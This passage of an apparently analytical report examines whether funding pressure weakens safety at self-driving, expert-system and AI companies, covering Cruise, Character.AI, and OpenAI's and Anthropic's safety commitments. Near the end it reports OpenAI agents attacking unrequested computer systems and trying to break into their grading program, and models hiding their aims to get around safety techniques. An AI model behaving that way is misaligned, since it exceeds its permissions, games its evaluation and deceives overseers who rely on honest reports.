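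Cruise, another self-driving company, started with venture money, but General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016 and remained its main owner. In 2018 GM announced that SoftBank's Vision Fund, a large technology fund, would invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, but would pay $1.35 billion of that only when the cars were ready for commercial use. This gave Cruise an unusually clear reward for launching, yet in 2019 it postponed its planned launch to do more testing. GM bought out SoftBank's stake in 2022, so the conditional payment can't explain what happened at Cruise in 2023.

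In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise informed the authorities, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. More than 100 employees had learned about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision.

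California suspended Cruise's driverless permit the day GM reported its quarterly earnings, according to Fortune (2024). Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deception and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But Cruise and GM were the law firm's clients. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding its robotaxi business the next month.

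The case is weak evidence about venture capital because GM, a listed carmaker, controlled Cruise. GM had its own reasons to want rapid growth, having told shareholders in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. But GM's part in the events is hard to judge because, as Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Quinn Emanuel described Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not describe GM's. The law firm also did not assess the safety of the cars, so its findings are more about openness with regulators than engineering.

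Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, took longer. Google tested an early version on its own employees, who were supposed to watch the road while the car drove itself on highways. Cameras showed them using their phones, putting on makeup and, in one case, sleeping. Google abandoned that product and decided to build a car that would not need a human to take over. Uber later relied on an operator to watch the road in much the same way.

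Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Arizona in 2020, 11 years after the project started. Venture funds are usually expected to sell their investments sooner than that. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, paid for most of the work from their advertising profits. Waymo first took outside money in 2020, including some from Andreessen Horowitz, after it had run cars without drivers on public roads. Its researchers have since reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Even with long-term funding, Waymo has missed launch targets and recalled its software several times.

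A company with a rich parent can probably be more cautious than a startup that needs another funding round. But Cruise had a rich parent too, and Uber could have paid for a second operator. Competition, managers' priorities and weak rules could explain the difference between these companies at least as well as the source of their money.

### Expert systems in the 1980s

An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A medical system might contain a rule that if a patient has certain symptoms and test results, a particular infection is likely. In the early 1980s, many people expected these programs to spread expert judgment cheaply across medicine, finance and manufacturing.

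One early success was XCON, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked customers' orders and worked out which cables, cabinets and other parts each computer needed. Digital estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

Venture investors backed startups that sold expert systems, tools for building them, or special computers for running them. Several, including Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and Symbolics, soon listed on the stock market. Governments also spent heavily. Japan began a ten-year project in 1982 to build a new generation of intelligent computers, and the US defence research agency DARPA started a large programme the next year. Public funding can also come with short deadlines. DARPA wanted regular demonstrations of a self-driving army vehicle, which gave its contractor a reason to prepare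 for the next demonstration instead of working on the general problem of computer vision.

Expert systems worked best on narrow problems with stable rules. On other problems they could fail badly, because they had no general knowledge and no way to detect questions outside their scope. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat gave the example of a medical program that might diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty old car. Keeping the rules up to date was also expensive. Digital's XCON system grew from fewer than 1,000 rules to more than 10,000, and the company had to keep rewriting them as its products changed. A customer who saw a good demonstration would not have discovered these costs until later.

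More testing would have found some of the mistakes, but the main weakness was in the method. Nobody knew how to write down enough common sense to make the programs dependable on unfamiliar problems.

The market for the special computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. DARPA cut its AI spending around the same time, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals. Many of the startups closed, merged or turned to other products.

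The less ambitious uses survived. Banks and insurers still use programs made of explicit rules to approve routine transactions, and hospitals use them to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. These programs do a limited job, and their owners can inspect each rule.

In 1984 Lenat tried to fix the underlying problem by starting Cyc, a project to write down millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge by hand. A research consortium of large companies paid for the first decade, and the work continued for many years afterwards. Cyc had far more time than a venture fund would have allowed, but it never gave computers general common sense. Some slow projects fail because the idea is wrong, and investors may be right not to fund them.

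### What the cases can and cannot show

In all three booms, some companies expanded before they had solved their main technical problem. Solar startups built factories for unfinished technology, Uber put more test cars on the road while its software was still misreading pedestrians, and companies sold expert systems that customers would struggle to maintain. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this, because a new factory or a larger fleet is easy to show to whoever controls the next payment. But expansion can also help a company learn, as when Uber's extra cars collected data its engineers needed.

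Only the self-driving companies physically injured outsiders in these examples. Losses from the other two booms fell mainly on investors, employees, customers and taxpayers.

These cases can't prove that venture capital made companies careless, because they are well known largely for what went wrong. Booms also produce more scandals just by producing more companies. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, investors funded an average of 213 startups in an active quarter and 95 in a quiet one. If one startup in ten is careless in either kind of market, there will be about 21 careless companies from an active quarter and about ten from a quiet one, even if the money made no company less careful.

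A fair test would include companies that stayed careful during a boom, and many biotechnology companies may qualify. They raised money from the same kinds of funds and went through many of the same booms, but they still had to test new drugs in clinical trials because they can't legally sell a drug without approval. Arizona, by contrast, required little of Uber beyond having someone able to direct the car if necessary. This comparison isn't controlled either, but it suggests that companies are more likely to keep doing careful work during a boom when they can't launch without it.

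### How the AI boom differs

The AI boom is much larger than the clean energy boom. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a single funding round of up to $40 billion, more than venture firms spent on clean energy startups from 2006 to 2011, even after adjusting for inflation. Cloud and chip companies supply much of the AI industry's money, so the boom's size reflects more than venture capital.

AI companies today also have far more revenue than expert-systems companies did. OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The entire expert-systems industry probably never had more than a few billion dollars in annual sales.

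Van den Heuvel and Popp blame weak demand for the clean energy bust, but the AI industry has not had that problem so far. AI investment is also consistent with their doubts about the importance of cost. Large models are extremely expensive to train and run, yet investors have paid for them because they expect enormous growth. High revenue doesn't rule out a bust, since a company can have millions of customers and still spend more than it earns.

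Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's results suggest that this boom will produce more original AI startups, and more failures among them. The results are a poor guide to the largest laboratories, because the average first investment in the active quarters they studied was only $5.9 million.

When clean energy funding tightened, investors kept funding software that could earn money soon and dropped much of the slower work. An AI company short of money would probably make similar choices, so safety research with no paying customer could be among the first things it cut.

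## How do investors affect safety choices in smaller AI companies?

Few AI startups do safety research like that of the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. Many startups build their products on models trained by others. Their safety choices are about what to claim for a product, who may use it, which data to use and which customers to refuse. Investors can influence all of these choices, but usually do so in private. Researchers have asked founders about this influence, and the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI has made its history unusually public.

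### What founders told researchers

For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage US startups in fields such as healthcare, business analytics and fitness. Many valued careful scientific work but found that investors and customers did not reward it. Two had presented the science behind their products to investors, who dismissed it as a "science project" or a "high school project".

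Thirteen people described "AI" as a vague term they used in order to look credible to people with money. One blamed the hype on investors' fear of missing a deal. A junior employee at a venture firm doesn't want to have to explain to the boss five years later why the firm turned down the next Lyft.

Investors and customers also had fixed ideas about what counts as a good score. One entrepreneur said that people wanted to see accuracy of at least 90 percent and didn't think about what the number measured. If a model fell short, the company could switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy, which counts the model as correct if the right answer is among its five best guesses rather than its three best. The same model might score 85 percent on top 3 and 92 percent on top 5.

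Another entrepreneur had used varied, realistic data so that the product would work well outside the company's own tests. Its scores then looked worse than those of competitors with more uniform data. An investor who compared only the scores might fund the less dependable product. This is the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where rewarding easily measured work draws effort away from other work.

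Some entrepreneurs also complained about timetables. AI products can need specialist staff, expensive labelled data and constant checks after launch. One entrepreneur thought investors who were used to ordinary software might set deadlines and targets that left too little time for this work. Another recalled that the investors in a previous startup wanted a lot of press coverage, both to raise the company's next round at a higher price and to look good to their limited partners. The entrepreneur thought the business needed to grow slowly instead.

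Six of the 23 were hesitant about venture capital, including one who compared it to rocket fuel because it suits very few businesses. Five mentioned crowdfunding, which raises money from many small investors who have little control over the company. One entrepreneur broke off talks with an investor who wanted a different kind of exit. Another looked for investors who would accept losing some sales for the sake of the company's values, and had already refused requests from clients. But one entrepreneur called the ability to decline money a luxury. Others were glad to have venture investors and relied on their advice and contacts.

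The entrepreneurs said the pressure affected their claims more than their products. By their account, they exaggerated to outsiders but tried to keep high standards inside the company. Exaggeration can still be dangerous, because customers who believe it may trust the product too much.

Winecoff and Watkins's sample was small and included no investors. They also found that customers could be as impressed by hype as investors were, so a startup without venture money would face some of the same pressure. Regulators also influenced products. One company moved away from AI products that an entrepreneur there believed could save lives, partly because they were so hard to get approved, and concentrated on something more profitable.

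The interviews are early evidence, since they took place before the release of ChatGPT. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a much larger survey, covered 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries. It found that knowledge of ethics principles and ways to reduce risk varied by role and region, but those comparisons don't isolate the effect of investors. Dyck and colleagues' fraud study is more useful on exaggeration. It found more fraud at startups with high valuations, as the entrepreneurs' complaints would suggest, but less where investors had more control, which doesn't fit those complaints.

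### Ethics policies that cost something

A startup can publish ethical principles for almost nothing, so Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI development*, asked AI startups whether their principles had ever led them to do something costly. The researchers received 225 replies in early 2021, a 6 percent response rate, and analysed 160 of the companies.

Of those 160 startups, 93 had ethical AI principles. Because of these principles, 37 had turned down business, 33 had stopped using some training data and ten had dismissed an employee. More than half of the startups with principles had taken at least one of these steps. *Start-ups and AI ethics*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of a version of the survey with more replies, gives similar results. It reports that 58 percent of the startups had a policy, and 40 percent had never given anything up because of it.

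Dropping data can delay a product or make it less accurate. Turning down business can protect people who aren't the startup's customers, for example when a company refuses to sell to an authoritarian police force. So at least some startups say they have given up money to prevent harm to outsiders. But founders who care about ethics were probably more likely to answer the survey, and respondents were describing their own behavior.

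Bessen and colleagues report in their abstract that startups with later-stage money from institutional investors were more likely to have principles. In their main calculation, however, these startups were about 25 percentage points less likely to have them. The positive result appears only in a calculation that combines two measures of funding. Probably fewer than 20 of the startups had raised later-stage money, so a handful of different answers could have changed the result. The paper also found little connection between funding and the costly steps.

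Ties to large technology companies mattered more. Startups that shared data with such a company were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them, and 15 points more likely to have dropped data. Startups that had dealt with the European Union's privacy law were also more likely to have principles and to have dropped data.

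Large companies may prefer to work with startups that are already careful, or they may pass on their own standards. Impink (2024) points out in *AI Startups and Ethics* that a startup's biased product could embarrass its large partner too. Impink adds that ethical steps are expensive for startups, which have no money to spare. An investor could provide that money, but a partner that controls data the startup needs may have more power to demand these steps.

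Depending on a large company can also give a startup a reason to want faster AI development. When Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to slow down, the news "spooked" some startups that buy their models, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. A startup would have good reason to worry if it had promised its investors a product that only next year's model can run. But a startup without outside investors would also lose sales if the model came late.

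### Do investors ask about safety before they invest?

Investors have financial reasons to ask startups about safety. Bessen and colleagues suggest that bad publicity could make a startup harder to sell, and that courts may eventually hold companies liable for biased products. The removal of AI cover from standard insurance policies in 2026 adds another reason, since an uninsured startup has to pay claims itself.

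But the investor's share of the loss may be small. In the earlier example, a fund received $230 million for its 20 percent of a company that sold for $1.15 billion. If the company had paid $50 million to settle a lawsuit before the sale, the fund would have received about $10 million less, and a lawsuit after the sale would normally have cost it nothing. Few investors would turn down a promising company to avoid that risk.

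Amnesty International accused leading venture firms in 2021 of ignoring human rights when they invest in technology. In November 2023 the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs published voluntary AI commitments, which more than 35 venture firms signed. The firms agreed to make reasonable efforts to consult the commitments when they vet AI startups, and to encourage the companies they fund to forecast risks and test their products for safety.

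Other investors are openly hostile to such efforts. A month earlier, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto that claimed there had been a long campaign against technology under names including "trust and safety" and "tech ethics".

The commitments and the manifesto are weak evidence of what investors do. A commitment has an effect only if it leads a firm to refuse a profitable deal or accept a delay it would otherwise have opposed, and venture firms rarely disclose such decisions. In Winecoff and Watkins's interviews, the clearest example of vetting for ethics was an entrepreneur who vetted potential investors.

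### Character.AI: growth, lawsuits and safeguards

Character.AI offers chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or invented friends. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021 after leaving Google, where they had worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. Google kept LaMDA from the public because of safety concerns, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit against Character.AI and its founders. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies worry about products that can say anything, while a startup could "just move faster". He said the plan had been to "launch as fast as we can".

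Character.AI opened its website in September 2022 and released a mobile app in May 2023. It raised $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

Character.AI was popular with children and teenagers. Its chatbots included characters from *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey*, the basic version was free, and until late 2025 the company accepted whatever birth date a user typed. Huang and Martineau (2025) reported in *Before Google’s $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning on Safety* that when user growth slowed in 2024, the interim chief executive told staff the start of the school year was partly responsible. They also found that employees had worried about the effect on children.

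In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI that gave Google a licence to the company's technology and brought its founders back to Google. The press reported at the time that the deal bought out the venture investors at about two and a half times the 2023 share price.

Juliana Peralta, aged 13, had already died by suicide in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, in early 2024. Both had become deeply attached to the chatbots. The company announced most of its safeguards for young users after the first family sued.

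| Date | Lawsuits and safeguards |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sewell's mother sues. On the same day, the company announces a suicide-prevention message, changes to the models that minors use, and a notice after an hour of chatting. |
| December 2024 | Two families sue in Texas over harm to their children. The company limits minors to characters that its staff have reviewed. |
| March 2025 | The company offers parents reports on how long their children use the product and which characters they talk to, but not on what the chats contain. |
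| September 2025 | Juliana's parents sue, and so do other families. |
| October 2025 | The company announces age checks and says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. |

Character.AI banned children from talking to its chatbots more than three years after the launch. The ban followed lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). It was easy to evade. Kentucky's complaint cites a December 2025 *60 Minutes* investigation in which researchers used a fake age to get in and clicked past a suicide-prevention message to keep chatting.

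The company told *60 Minutes* that it had always put users' safety first. It settled several of the families' lawsuits in 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Those cases will therefore not decide whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

### Bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It blamed its high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators.

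The company's costs alone could have ruined it. The chief executive said in a court declaration, which 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny summarises, that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025. Its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company then cut staff, added more ways to charge users and replaced its own models with cheaper open-weight ones, but in August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

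The safeguards may have made it harder to earn money. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* reports that users complained about new filters and age checks, but also about advertisements and a worse model. Because computing costs were so far above revenue, the bankruptcy is weak evidence that either doing or neglecting safety work ruins a startup.

Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November, 42 attorneys general tried to block a sale of users' data. They said 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million US accounts belonged to minors.

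In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company announced on December 2 that a new firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. Both deals still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that a fund called Octave Fund I owns all of Smirks and Pangs, so the new owner would again be a venture investor.

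### Did investors push Character.AI to hurry?

Kentucky accuses the company and its founders of putting "blitzscaling" ahead of children's safety. The complaint quotes Shazeer's interviews, rather than instructions from investors, to show that they hurried. Some passages are blacked out in the public version, so the state may have more evidence.

Andreessen Horowitz doesn't seem to have been the source of the founders' wish to launch quickly, since the website opened before the 2023 round. Shazeer said Google was probably cautious because of how much it was risking compared with how much it could gain. A company with little to lose can ignore dangers that would worry a richer one, whoever owns its shares. But venture capital helped such a company reach millions of people with the kind of product that Google had held back.

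Nobody outside Character.AI knows whether its investors ever discussed age checks, but critics can reasonably suspect that pressure from investors discouraged strict ones. A startup that has just raised money at a valuation of $1 billion has to grow quickly to justify it, and strict checks would have driven away some users. The company's leaders certainly watched user growth closely, but any company that depends on subscriptions or advertising would do the same.

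If the reports of the buyout are correct, the 2023 investors also had little say in Character.AI's decisions after August 2024. Their influence therefore can't explain why the company took more than a year after that to stop minors from having open-ended chats, though they may share responsibility for what it did between the 2023 round and the buyout.

The buyout is a clearer example of Broughman and Wansley's concern about harms that appear only after investors have sold. The investors reportedly more than doubled their money two months before the first wrongful-death lawsuit. The two winning bids in the bankruptcy total about $52 million, some of it not in cash, and the company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Families who have not yet settled may recover little from the company, while the investors who sold in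 2024 will probably keep their gains.

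## What have OpenAI and Anthropic done when growth and caution conflicted?

Character.AI's investors left almost no public record of what they wanted from the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to study because both published safety promises that outsiders could compare with what they later did. Both later weakened or failed to keep some of those promises, and when they gave a reason, it was usually competition. Investors may also have pressured them, since a company is unlikely to announce that its investors asked it to be less careful.

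### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Other teams wanted the same chips to train and run products, so keeping the promise would have left less computing power for that work.

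The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI spread its work among other research teams. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20 percent. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1 to 2 percent.

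The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by then and had 50,000 a year later, the team would have been entitled to 2,000, or 4 percent of the later total. A small share of the total therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests are better evidence, because they show that the team needed more chips than OpenAI would give it.

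These reports describe a contest for chips inside the company, with no investor or rival forcing the decision. But products brought in revenue and helped OpenAI raise money, while the superalignment team worked on a problem that might not arise for years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict that the superalignment team would be the one left short of chips.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to get ahead of Google, and safety staff had only nine days for their tests. The Washington Post reported that staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners.

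The Journal also reported that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In an assessment published that August, OpenAI rated the persuasiveness of the model's writing just above the threshold between low and medium risk, and its rules allowed it to release medium-risk models. A longer test that produced the same rating would not have stopped the launch, but OpenAI could not have known this on launch day.

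In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months, and attributed the change to competition. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Automation can speed up tests that a computer can run overnight, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

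GPT-4o is the clearest case of OpenAI hurrying a launch, reportedly because of a rival's event. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that October, and having a popular new model presumably helped it raise the money, but neither newspaper reported that investors influenced the launch date.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the danger had actually changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It does not appear to have announced any such adjustment.

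Anthropic had adopted a similar clause in October 2024. The reasoning is that once one company has released a dangerous system, a second adds little risk. Suppose a rival's system has raised the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1 to 5 percent, and OpenAI's would raise it to 5.5 percent. OpenAI could reasonably call that a small increase. But if five more companies reasoned the same way and each added another half a percentage point, the chance would reach 8 percent.

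In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its 2023 commitment to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. According to TIME, Anthropic instead promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

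Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also pointed to slow progress on government rules and the difficulty of measuring how dangerous a model is. Kaplan denied that the company was giving in to commercial pressure. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier. The timing might make an outsider suspicious, but even without pressure from investors, a company would know that a pause would let its rivals pass it.

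In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company's firm promise slows its rivals. Anthropic gave up much of that effect by making its commitment depend on what its rivals did. The loss may be small, though, because neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have slowed down in response to Anthropic's first policy, although both wrote similar policies after it was published.

### Anthropic's call to slow down

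In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become much faster. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet.

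The essay proposes three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it would take regardless of what its rivals did.

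Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises, but the slowdown itself would come from the agreement among companies. Amodei argues that the agreement would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint depends on companies learning quickly whether their rivals have slowed down, and evaluators inside each company could tell them. Competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

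Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies backed the call within days. They included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slower development overall. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and Amodei says the company has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

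It is hard to tell whether Anthropic has slowed down, because it has not shown how fast it would otherwise have gone. The company released a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that same month. This doesn't contradict the September essay, which says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

Also in September 2026, Altman decided not to list OpenAI on the stock market that year, citing safety. He had already told TIME that "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to ThePrint. At the time of the interview, OpenAI was holding back its Astra model until it passed new safety checks. Astra was available by the autumn, so any delay was short.

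Altman has also told staff that progress on self-improving AI could be a reason to stay private longer, because "technology and the world may change in surprising ways", The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* reports. The argument has some force, because a private company does not publish quarterly results and its managers don't have to watch the share price fall when they delay a product. But a listed company has to tell the public more about its risks.

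OpenAI also had financial reasons to delay its listing. In June, before Altman gave safety as the reason, The New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027. OpenAI's advisers were worried about volatile technology shares and the weak performance of SpaceX's stock after its listing, according to The Decoder. Altman reportedly wanted a $1 trillion valuation, but private investors had last valued OpenAI at $730 billion. Finance chief Sarah Friar had argued for 2027 when Altman still wanted to list in late 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?*. The Decoder adds that Anthropic's growth looked stronger, so OpenAI risked a lower price if it listed then.

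Altman may have been sincere about safety, but OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing is weak evidence of that, because the company might well have waited anyway. Postponing a listing also doesn't by itself slow AI development.

At least one large investor seems to have wanted OpenAI to list without delay. According to Quartz (2026), SoftBank had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI and carried a $40 billion short-term loan, and its shares fell more than 12 percent on the day the news of a possible delay came out. Amazon may also have had an interest in a listing. When it agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion, it made $35 billion of that conditional, and The Information had reported that the conditions could include a listing or the achievement of AGI. Venture investors set similar milestones for startups, but for much smaller sums. So OpenAI's managers could apparently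 disappoint major investors about when they would be able to exit, whatever the reason for a delay.

### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must give the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" and requires it to balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in such a filing, which makes it more reliable than an essay in some respects. But lawyers have a reason to list every possible risk, so a warning does not show how likely Anthropic considers the danger.

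Anthropic told investors that its position on safety could cost them money. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the company says it has supported rules that could limit its products "or otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". Anthropic also warned that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than less open competitors. In another passage, it says it has proposed working with the government and other developers on standards for using AI to speed up AI development, so that safety work can keep pace.

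Those passages are about rules and standards for the industry. Mowshowitz's commentary on the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. That matches the September essay and the February policy. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would pay for safety, because it wants to look like a normal business to investors.

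The clearest conflict between growth and caution concerns Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz, the filing presents recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic can hardly give up a process it considers essential to survival unless its rivals do too.

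Anthropic tells investors that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If the models behaved badly in that work, they could weaken the safety research or introduce faults into future models. Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, which may make it harder to measure how well they are aligned.

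Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects AI helping to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. Extra staff and chips must not account for most of the doubling.

Over two weeks Anthropic changed what it told investors about this risk. Zinner compared the three versions.

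| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
| November 2 | It had already failed to notice one in time in the past. It might "imminently meet" the threshold. |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. |

METR had reviewed the evidence for Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. Outsiders can't check the November decision in the same way because Anthropic has withheld its forecasts for future models, saying they could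 help other developers go faster.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, reaching a threshold without adequate safeguards would have meant a pause. Under the plans Zinner describes for this threshold, however, Anthropic's research can continue to speed up while the company records its most important AI development work, uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and other AI systems, does more security research and tests its models' alignment more systematically.

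Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic counts harm to other people only where it might become a cost to the company. For example, the filing omits the loss of skills among workers who rely too much on AI. That loss is a good example of an external harm, but we can learn little about Anthropic in particular from its omission, because the law requires every company's filing to describe risks to investors. Chakravorti proposes a second document describing the risks to everyone else.

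### What the companies spend on safety

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish yearly totals for the money, staff or computing power it devotes to safety. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, reducing and explaining AI's risks, but he gave no number. The superalignment pledge is the only public promise by either company to give safety work a fixed share of its computing power.

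The available staff figures are few and partial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that the company once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that departures had reduced the number to about 16. His estimate depends on whom he counted. Anthropic said in its October 2024 policy that protecting its more dangerous models from theft would probably require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks. That work protects the public from criminals who might steal a model, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company would pay for much of it anyway.

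Anthropic reports its computing costs in detail. They fell from 160 percent of revenue in 2025 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese account of its filing, Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). A similar figure for computing power used in safety research would be more useful than a count of staff, especially now that AI models do some of the research. It would need a careful definition of safety research, since safety and capability work overlap.

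Safety spending at both companies has probably risen enormously in dollars because the companies have grown so much. If investor pressure were pushing safety work aside, the effect would more likely show up as a decline in safety's share of computing power or staff. Nobody outside the companies can calculate that share without the missing totals.

### How much waiting would cost

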